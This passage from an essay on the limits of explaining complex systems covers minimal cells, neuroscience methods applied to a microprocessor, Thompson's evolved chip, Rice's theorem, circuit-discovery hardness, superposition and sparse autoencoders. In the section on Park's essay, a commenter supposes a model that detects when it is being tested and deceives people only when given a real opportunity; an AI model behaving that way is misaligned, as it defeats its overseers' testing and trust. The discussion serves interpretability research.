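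The company Eon Systems announced earlier in 2026 that it had put a simulated fly brain in control of a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain was based on the simulation by Shiu and colleagues and that Eon had not released the link to the body, which was the new part.

### The smallest cell

In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute took a synthetic bacterium with 901 genes and removed as many as they could. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes and needs nearly all of them to live or to grow at a reasonable rate. Yet according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, nobody could give a specific function for 149 of them, or even a broad functional category for 79 of those.

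Biologists have since explained some of these mystery genes. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, looked for the genes' functions as an engineer would. Some probably do jobs that researchers had overlooked, such as removing damaged proteins.

Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, predicted functions for about a quarter of the 56 protein-making genes that were still unexplained, leaving about 42. It is fairer to compare this number with the roughly 65 genes that were a complete mystery in 2016 than with the original 149, because biologists had a rough idea of what 84 of those did. The new functions are only predictions. For example, one of the 56 genes resembles genes for sugar transporters in other bacteria, and the cell has genes for processing certain sugars but no known way to bring them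 in.

The remaining genes are hard to explain partly because biologists usually identify a protein by finding a relative whose function is already known. Among the 56 proteins, 61% contained no recognisable segment shared with other proteins, compared with 11% in the cell as a whole. This looks like a shortage of data and experiments. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism* makes a similar argument about biology in general. Nothing about these genes suggests that their functions would be hard to describe once found.

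Researchers can meanwhile simulate much of what the cell does. *Minimal cells, maximal knowledge* describes a model of the metabolism of JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version that grows better. Let $v$ be the list of reaction rates, and let $S$ record how much of each chemical every reaction makes or uses up. The model finds the rates that build new cell material fastest, subject to

$$Sv = 0, \qquad v_{\min} \le v \le v_{\max}$$

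The first condition keeps chemicals from piling up or running out. Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues went further and simulated how chemical amounts change over a whole cell cycle. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, their simulation generally matched experiments and showed how shortages slow protein production.

It also left 30 essential genes with no known function. A real cell would die without these genes, but the simulated cell grows without whatever they do, so a simulation can reproduce growth well and still leave out something vital.

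### Fixing a radio

Perhaps biologists have enough data and use it badly. The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik argued this in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), after noticing that some proteins seemed to become more mysterious as researchers published more papers about them. One cancer-related protein was already the subject of more than 23,000 papers.

He imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's broken transistor radio, which had about a hundred components. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove parts one at a time or shoot the radios with metal particles. Someone would find that the music stops without a certain wire, and someone else would name the aerial the Most Important Component. These methods might be enough to fix a radio with one burnt-out part. They wouldn't help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because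 those parts would look normal and have the right connections.

Lazebnik argued that an engineer could fix the radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits. He rejected the excuse that cells are too complex for this approach. A method that struggles with a radio is unlikely to do better on a cell. He also thought that things seem complex when people don't understand them, as the inside of his radio would to most biologists but not to an engineer.

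Lazebnik's criticism of the methods is convincing, and the equations for feed-forward loops show that a more exact language can help explain cells. But engineers developed their language for machines they designed themselves, so it may suit cells less well. Lazebnik admitted that his radio was still broken partly because he had lost its circuit diagram.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017) turned this joke into an experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record everything in it while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

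First they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Of these, 1,565 had no effect when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two. The 385 do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, and a different set of games would have picked out different transistors, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

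Next they looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found some whose activity was strongly related to the brightness, although they knew that none of these had a direct role in setting it. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation.

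Other methods did slightly better. One tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers (which hold numbers) affect the accumulator (where results build up), but it missed some of the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. None of this revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

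This is the clearest case of weak methods. The data had no gaps, and complexity can't explain the failure, because computing students learn how such a chip works. But the test was also harsh. The chip was tested only while starting the games, not during play, and Jonas and Kording acknowledged that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. An engineer would probably have begun with an experiment like that. That is much harder with a brain, because even a simple task involves attention, several senses and movement at once.

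### A simulated fish

More recently, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used AI to look for the explanation. The researchers recorded 36 groups of neurons in a simulated young zebrafish. Like real zebrafish, it turns to follow a moving scene, and every connection in the circuit it uses to do this is known. A language model wrote hundreds of programs to predict the neurons' activity, and a search procedure kept improving the most promising ones. The programs learned from three patterns of movement, and the researchers kept a fourth for testing.

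The best program's errors on the familiar patterns were nearly ten times smaller than those of leading forecasting methods, but it did badly on the fourth pattern. It also got the circuit wrong, relying on connections within a group of neurons that has none and missing most of the real inputs to that group.

Lueckmann and colleagues then gave the search the general layout of the circuit and the connections between neurons, but not the strength or sign (whether it excites or inhibits) of any connection. The best program now did much better on the fourth pattern. It also recovered the strengths and signs, with less than a thirtieth of the previous error.

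A correct explanation can also look wrong when some of the data is missing. When given no information about what the fish was seeing, the true circuit predicted activity less accurately than a rule that assumed activity would stay at its average level.

The simulated fish suggests that a wiring diagram and good recordings are enough to work out a circuit, but a similar approach did not work well when Randi and colleagues fitted connection strengths to the worm's wiring. Unlike the worm, the simulated fish has no chemicals drifting between its neurons, no noise in its recordings and no parts the researchers couldn't observe. This difference supports the view that the worm's problem is largely missing data, although 36 groups of neurons are too few to show how well the method would work on a whole brain.

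### Thompson's evolved chip

The evolved circuit that the engineer refused to examine has a famous real counterpart. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to arrange 100 cells, on a chip that a computer can rewire, into a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Thompson started with 50 random designs and tested every candidate on the real chip. After 5,000 generations, which took two or three weeks, the output switched cleanly between high and low as the tone changed.

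This was surprising because the circuit had no clock. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long.

Thompson found that only 32 cells mattered. A few of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. The circuit was reliable only across the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The evolved circuit relied on physical quirks that engineers deliberately ignore so that they can think about each part separately.

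Later analysis explained much of this. While the incoming wave is high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 billionths of a second. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the wave drops, the output correctly reflects how long the wave was high. The analysts checked the chip's power use, measured its internal signals and built a detector for very brief pulses, but found no activity between the circuit settling and the wave dropping. The circuit also did not work when they simulated it or rebuilt it from separate chips.

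They worked out how most of the circuit turns a short burst of oscillation into a steady output. They also explained the unconnected cells, which lie along or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical. They never found out what keeps a trace of the wave's length while the circuit is still, though they suspected charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon.

Of these cases, the chip gives the best evidence that complexity itself can hinder understanding. It has very few parts, but they affect one another through routes that no circuit diagram shows, so nobody could study them one at a time. Even here, the one thing nobody explained was a physical effect that the analysts had no way to measure. They could still rule out the serious worry that the circuit might work for a long time and then suddenly misbehave. Each time the incoming wave goes high, it resets the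 whole circuit to the same state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up from one cycle to the next.

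## What mathematics proves about the limits of explanation

Decades of failure to explain a worm or a chip don't prove that no explanation exists, though they may suggest it. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a task is impossible, or that it would take longer than anyone could wait, and people who think AI is too complex to understand often cite such proofs.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine whether a program's behaviour has a particular property for all programs. The property can be anything about what a program does, such as opening a certain valve, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

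The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always tell whether another program will finish or run for ever. If a checking program could do this, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would therefore be wrong about the second program.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would open the valve. To find out whether some program P finishes, a programmer could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

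Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program and always answers yes or no. A checker may still handle some programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a neural network that reads an input of limited length and computes one output, because such a network always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs. If a language model reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible inputs. Nobody could test them all, but that limit doesn't come from Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes more relevant when a model works as an agent with no limit on how many steps it takes or how many notes it keeps.

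People can also prove things about one particular program. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. The Australian research group Trustworthy Systems wrote it in 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. By 2009 the group had proved that 7,500 of the lines of C do what a mathematical description of the kernel requires. The proof runs to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote it by hand, and a computer checked every step. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years.

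Testing can reveal bugs, but as the seL4 project points out on its website, only a proof can show that there are none. Downer's difficulty was that nobody can test a jetliner for a billion hours. A proof avoids this by covering every input at once.

The proof still relies on assumptions. It left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. According to seL4, faults could remain there and in the handling of the processor's fast memory, all of which people have reviewed by hand. Later work extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, which translates C into that code. The hardware still has to work as its makers intended. Trustworthy Systems also warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't capture.

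That last problem is much worse for AI. The seL4 team could write down exactly what a kernel should do, but nobody can do the same for what makes advice harmful. Programmers can prove narrower things, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will alter a network's answer. The Alignment Research Center has looked for fuller explanations of tiny models.

The labour of writing proofs is a practical barrier, and it is shrinking. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model found a proof about a famous logic problem and verified it the next day with the proof-checking language Lean.

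### Explanations too long to hold in mind

Most conceivable things have no short description, and this can be proved by counting. There are $2^n$ different strings of $n$ binary digits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ digits that could describe them. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. Little follows from this about AI models, because most of those strings are noise and training doesn't pick weights at random.

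In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found that it is almost never possible to prove that a particular string of digits, such as the one that encodes an AI model, has no shorter description. Suppose mathematicians could prove that some string has no description shorter than a billion digits. A short program could then go through all valid proofs in order until it reached one of this kind, and print the string. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a billion digits, which is a contradiction. Such proofs are therefore impossible above a certain length, which is tiny compared with the size of an AI model. The claim that a capable model has no shorter description has to rest on evidence, such as failed attempts to compress one.

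Hendrycks and Hiscott made a more practical version of the argument in AI Frontiers. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and one terabyte can hold about a trillion letters of text. They doubt that anyone could explain such a model in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they reason, people might not have needed such a large model. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out the images containing a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. A summary could describe a model's main features, but it would omit the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where accidents start.

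This argument is convincing for complete explanations, since a paragraph that predicted all of a model's answers could replace the model. The argument doesn't apply to partial explanations. Carnot's formula, for example, is true of every steam engine but can't do an engine's work. Hendrycks and Hiscott also report that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior little, which suggests that a good part of the terabyte is redundant.

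It also isn't clear that an explanation has to fit in a paragraph. No member of the seL4 team could keep the whole proof in mind, and they relied on the computer to check that its parts fitted together. An explanation as long as a terabyte of weights would fill about 330 million pages of 3,000 letters each. At two minutes a page, some 5,600 people working full time, fewer than a large company employs, could read it in a year, though they wouldn't necessarily understand it.

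Whether people can use a long explanation piece by piece depends on what they want to know. To learn why a model gave one wrong answer, they might need only the pages about the parts involved, if the model is nearly decomposable. The investigators of the Aloha accident had to understand glue, rivets and salt water, but not the engines. To be sure that a model will never do something, people must know that no other page contains an exception. They would need either a computer to check every page or a good reason to believe that most pages don't matter. The compression argument is therefore a much stronger objection to assurance than to diagnosis. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons than trace individual mechanisms.

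A short description doesn't guarantee understanding either. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, so its training code, the rules of Go and a record of how it generated its random numbers would completely describe its weights. But someone can understand the training code without understanding the network it produces, as Lillicrap and Kording found with other networks.

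### Systems that have no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. His favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule.

Under one rule, known as rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and otherwise turns white. Starting from a single black cell, the cell $k$ places from the centre after $n$ steps is black exactly when $n+k$ is even and

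$$\binom{n}{(n+k)/2}$$

is odd. This number is odd when every 1 in the binary form of $(n+k)/2$ lines up with a 1 in the binary form of $n$. By comparing about 20 digits, anyone can work out a cell in the millionth row without working out the rows before it.

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell turns black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The column below the starting cell looks random, and Wolfram has long suspected that it has no comparable shortcut.

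Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no shortcut. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that, for any reasonable time limit, there are problems that a computer can't solve within that limit but can solve with somewhat more time. But they constructed those problems for the proof, and the theorem doesn't establish whether rule 30, a forest or a language model is irreducible.

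In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram applied his idea to AI. He used grids in which every cell follows one of two simple rules, and looked for an arrangement of rules that would keep a pattern alive for exactly 50 steps. A program changed one cell's rule at a time and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. It easily found solutions, but most looked to Wolfram as if they just happened to work. He could design a simple one himself by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but the program normally didn't find it. He concluded that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. He thought researchers might explain limited pockets of these computations, but shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

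Wolfram judged his grids irreducible because he looked at pictures of them and saw no mechanism, but he didn't prove it. Thompson's evolved chip also seemed to have no mechanism until people spent time measuring it. Wolfram also used fixed goals, which gave Kashtan and Alon tangled circuits instead of modular ones.

Some order remained even in one of his own experiments. He trained a grid to compute a function that takes only a few values, using starting rows with a single black cell. Then he tried every possible starting row, including kinds not used in training. The most common result was a blank row, but the next two most common were the correct form for an answer of 0 or 1.

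Peter Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) used irreducibility to argue against mechanistic interpretability, the research into how a trained model's internal parts compute its outputs. Park compared an AI agent and its surroundings to an ecosystem. Ecologists struggle to predict what an invasive species will do because living things and their environment keep changing one another. If AI agents are irreducible in the same way, studying their circuits won't reveal how they will behave in a new environment, and the most efficient way to find out is to run them there. As a warning, Park cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up that made little progress. A commenter who had worked in neuroscience suspected that the project's problem was ordinary mismanagement and hype instead.

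Park accepted that some coarse predictions are still possible. Nobody can say which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but ecologists can roughly forecast the mix of species. He thought such predictions would be narrow and would come from simple principles, not from a model's internal details.

A commenter named Erik replied that details can support coarse predictions. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might learn something important about a model without predicting a single sentence of its output, for example that part of it checks whether it is being tested and that its behaviour changes a great deal when they alter the result. Erik also pointed out that running a model is a bad way to discover whether it would deceive people, since it may deceive them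 only when it has a real opportunity.

Another commenter, Beth, said the argument would prove too much, because people who know someone's goals and habits can predict a good deal about them. Park agreed, and said his main point was how hard it is to read intentions from a brain. He had also granted in the essay that a detailed understanding of large models might be possible with enough time and computing power, so by his own account the barrier is practical.

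Irreducibility rules out a complete forecast of what an agent will do in a world that nobody can forecast, but it leaves open which facts about the agent can be predicted. Broad patterns remain predictable, which is only partly reassuring because one disastrous action by an AI agent wouldn't average out like the motion of atoms in a gas.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it might take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is for a computer to find circuits in a neural network. A circuit here is a set of connected neurons that can do one of the network's jobs on its own, such as labelling a particular photograph as a cat.

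Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this quickly. The class NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a quick method.

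Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit is NP-hard by showing that it is at least as hard as a known puzzle. Suppose a host wants to know whether 20 of 1,000 guests all know one another. There are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ groups of 20 to consider. The host can turn the guest list into a network with four layers:

- One input neuron switches on all the neurons in the next layer.
- That layer has one neuron for each guest.
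- The third layer has one neuron for each pair of acquaintances, which fires only if the neurons for both guests are on.
- One output neuron fires only if at least 190 pair neurons are firing, because 20 people make $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs.

Suppose a host wants to know whether any 20 people on a guest list all know one another, a puzzle that is NP-hard. A neural network can represent the list with an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each guest and one for each pair of acquaintances. The network fires if the list has at least 190 pairs. For a circuit of just 212 of its neurons to fire too, it must include the input, the output and 190 pairs, which leaves room for only 20 guests. Twenty guests can make 190 pairs only if they all know one another, so a quick way to find small circuits would also solve the host's puzzle quickly.

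Settling for a nearly minimal circuit doesn't help in general. Unless P equals NP, no quick method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of it a researcher chooses. But some related tasks are much easier:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find neurons that respond to every input in one set and none in another | Quick |
| Find a circuit of any size that gives the network's answer on one input, and one neuron that it can't do without | Quick |
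| Find a small circuit that gives the network's answer on one input | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer on one input | NP-hard |
| Find a small circuit that gives the network's answer on every possible input | NP-hard, and probably harder still |

The second task is quick because a computer can use binary search. If it removes a network's neurons in a fixed order, the network gives the right answer at the start but not by the end, so some single removal must break it. The computer can find such a removal by testing the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains a break, and so on. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests.

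The resulting circuit may contain many useless neurons, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some mixed results in interpretability. A popular automated method tests components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's behaviour. It is good at finding circuits with at least one essential part, but unlikely to find the smallest circuit or one that works on all inputs. Similarly, the biologists who stripped a bacterium down to 473 genes learned a great deal from a cell that needs nearly all its genes, but they did not show that no smaller set would work.

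### Which results survived October 2026

The hardness results rest mainly on two unproved conjectures. The first is that P and NP are different. The second, which specialists write as FPT ≠ W[1], concerns problems in which one important number is small, such as the 20 in the party puzzle. Checking every group of $k$ among $n$ guests takes roughly $n^k$ steps. A method that took $2^k \times n$ steps would be far faster, because $2^{20}$ is only about a million. The second conjecture implies that the party puzzle has no method of this general kind, where the explosive growth depends on $k$ alone. Adolfi and colleagues used this conjecture and their party network, which has only four layers, to show that keeping a network shallow, or its weights small, doesn't make small circuits easy to find.

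For years the best reason to believe the second conjecture was the exponential time hypothesis, which implies it. 3-SAT is the problem of setting $n$ switches to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with $n$ in the worst case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the hypothesis. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed it.

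The refutation doesn't settle P versus NP, as Enter.co notes, so the basic result that small circuits are hard to find still stands. The second conjecture is still open but has lost its main support, so the results about shallow networks and small weights are less secure than they looked in 2025.

The new method is also far from fast. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly

$$e^{\,n/\sqrt{\log n}}$$

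For a million switches, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3.7, so the number of steps would still have more than 100,000 digits. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, called the refutation "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

### Worst cases and typical cases

These theorems are all about the worst case. They prove that any quick method must fail on some networks, but nobody would train a network like the one in the party puzzle. 3-SAT is also hard in the worst case, but MIT's lecture notes *SAT Algorithms* (2020) say that programs often solve such problems very efficiently in practice, although some real examples defeat them. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the search for a small circuit on one input into a problem of this kind and use the same programs. That won't work for circuits that must be right on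 every input, because checking even one candidate could mean trying all the inputs.

They defend studying the worst case by arguing that nobody knows what structure real networks have, and they think the evidence so far suggests that this structure doesn't make the search easy. Existing methods often identify different neurons as part of the same circuit, or find circuits that work on the test examples but fail on others. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which the circuits changed markedly when researchers merely paraphrased the prompts they used to define a behaviour.

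This is evidence that the methods are unreliable, but hardness is only one possible cause. As Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge, a network may contain many circuits that can each do the same job. That would make it easier to find one, but two searches could return different circuits, and each would look like the explanation.

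## Can the individual neurons of an AI model be understood?

To explain how the parts of a network work together, we first have to know what each part does, and the obvious part to start with is the neuron. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, a model that Google had built in 2014 to recognise what photographs show. Many of the model's neurons had a function that a person could name, such as detecting curves or dogs' heads. Neuron 4e:55 did not seem to have one, because it fired for cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

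The researchers considered whether these things had something in common and decided that they didn't. Images they generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A network made mostly of polysemantic neurons would be hard to study neuron by neuron, because nobody could tell from 4e:55 firing whether the photograph showed a pet or a car.

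They also traced the connections of a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, the information about cars seemed to spread into several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

### Three features in two neurons

The explanation that much of the field came to accept is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to keep track of three features:

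| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 1 | 1 |

If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two activations, neurons in the next layer can tell the pictures apart with simple sums:

$$\text{cat} = \max(0,\ n_1 - n_2)$$

$$\text{car} = \max(0,\ n_2 - n_1)$$

$$\text{boat} = \max(0,\ n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

Each sum is 1 for its own kind of picture and 0 for the other two. But a person who looked only at neuron 1 would see it fire for both cats and boats, and could spend a long time looking for something they have in common.

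The trick fails when a cat and a car appear together. Both neurons then have a value of 1, so the boat sum gives 1 and the other two give 0. If one picture in 100 has a cat, one in 100 has a car, and the two are independent, this error happens once in 10,000 pictures, which is rare enough to make the third feature worthwhile. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained tiny networks on artificial features and showed that the networks stored them this way when each feature was rare enough. The researchers could check this because they had made up the features themselves, but nobody has a list of the features in a real model.

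Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but other things could too. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this point, and a commenter illustrated it with a neuron that tracks entropy, a quantity from thermodynamics. The neuron would fire more when a gas gets hotter and when two different gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would conclude that the neuron responds to two unrelated things.

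### OpenAI's attempt to describe every neuron

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used the AI model GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what each neuron seemed to respond to, based on passages of text and the neuron's activation on each word. Then it used only this description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

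About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means the description accounts for roughly half the variation in the neuron's activity ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). This scoring method was generous, because half the passages were ones on which the neuron fired unusually strongly. On random passages alone, about 0.2% of neurons scored above 0.7.

A low score could mean that a neuron had no single meaning or that GPT-4 had described it badly. Many researchers accepted the first explanation and stopped studying neurons directly.

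### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, it makes sense to look for the overlapping features instead of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that attempts this. Researchers run the model on a great deal of text and record the activations in one layer as a list of numbers $x$. The autoencoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

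$$f = \max(0,\ Wx + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, scaled to have length 1, and $f_i$ is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the patterns to reduce

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises the use of many patterns at once, hence the word "sparse". The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty. After training, the researchers read the passages on which each $f_i$ is largest and try to describe what those passages have in common.

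In the example with three pictures, a boat gives the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild these from the cat and car patterns, each at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or from a separate boat pattern at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the autoencoder can learn a boat pattern without anyone specifying it in advance. It would still use the boat pattern for a cat beside a car, because the two neurons have the same values in both cases.

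The first results looked very good. In 2023 Anthropic tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and a rater scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. The next year Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature at a very high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the network from *Zoom In* and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

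Larger autoencoders gave less tidy results. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Willison (2024) looked at random features and found one that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. All three may involve answering to an authority, but people can find a theme in almost any three things. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's real activations with the autoencoder's copies, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and features turned out to be vaguer than they first appeared. One labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text. Other researchers trained autoencoders on networks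 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that common scoring methods were poor at distinguishing the resulting features from those of trained networks.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison that counted heavily against sparse autoencoders. The task was to detect users who wanted help to do harm. The simplest approach is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. Probes that could use only a few of the autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had hoped for the reverse, because a feature that captured the model's own idea of harmful intent should have worked well on new kinds of prompt. The team gave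 sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterwards.

### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata's earlier work had left him pessimistic, but he changed his mind after going back to the old neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the startup Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, he argued that he and the rest of the field had misread their best-known evidence.

He had seen the pictures that activate neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might all show. He decided it was a V shape. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

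It is fair to be suspicious of a theme that someone found afterwards, as with God, the doctor and the Admiralty, but the V shape can be tested on new pictures. An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, proposed this kind of test. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should activate it. The explainer reported that researchers had tried such tests and that neurons of this kind fired only for cats and cars. The foxes and pool tables suggest that this was wrong about 4e:55. The V shape is a weaker explanation for the cats' legs that *Zoom In* also listed.

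Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the underlying feature they share. The essay is now closer to *Zoom In* on what the neuron does, but the two still differ on why it detects both cats and cars.

Cammarata also reinterpreted the car information that spread into dog neurons. For this to be superposition, a later neuron has to recover the car from the combination, as the sums in the example recover the boat. He found no neuron that did this, and he knew of no other published circuit with the right structure.

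Next he looked for another reason why the last layer of InceptionV1 had been so hard to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. By his count, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were now easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had a single car neuron where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

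This seems inconsistent with superposition, which should get worse when neurons are scarce. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network with enough neurons will give individual neurons clear meanings, while one with too few will spread its features across many neurons. The two results may be compatible, since a network that recognises photographs can save neurons by no longer distinguishing one kind of car from another. A language model may be less able to drop such distinctions, because it has to predict the exact next word.

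### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it acquires related meanings, much as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think it had combined two things at random.

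Several other neurons seemed random until he looked more closely. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on encoded web addresses. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali also involved "pr". Another neuron fired for the *Titanic* and for unrelated passages. In many of those passages the next word was "boat", which his software had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

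The difference between the two explanations matters for safety. If a neuron's meanings spread by association, a person who knows one of them can guess roughly where to look for others, but under superposition the others could be anything.

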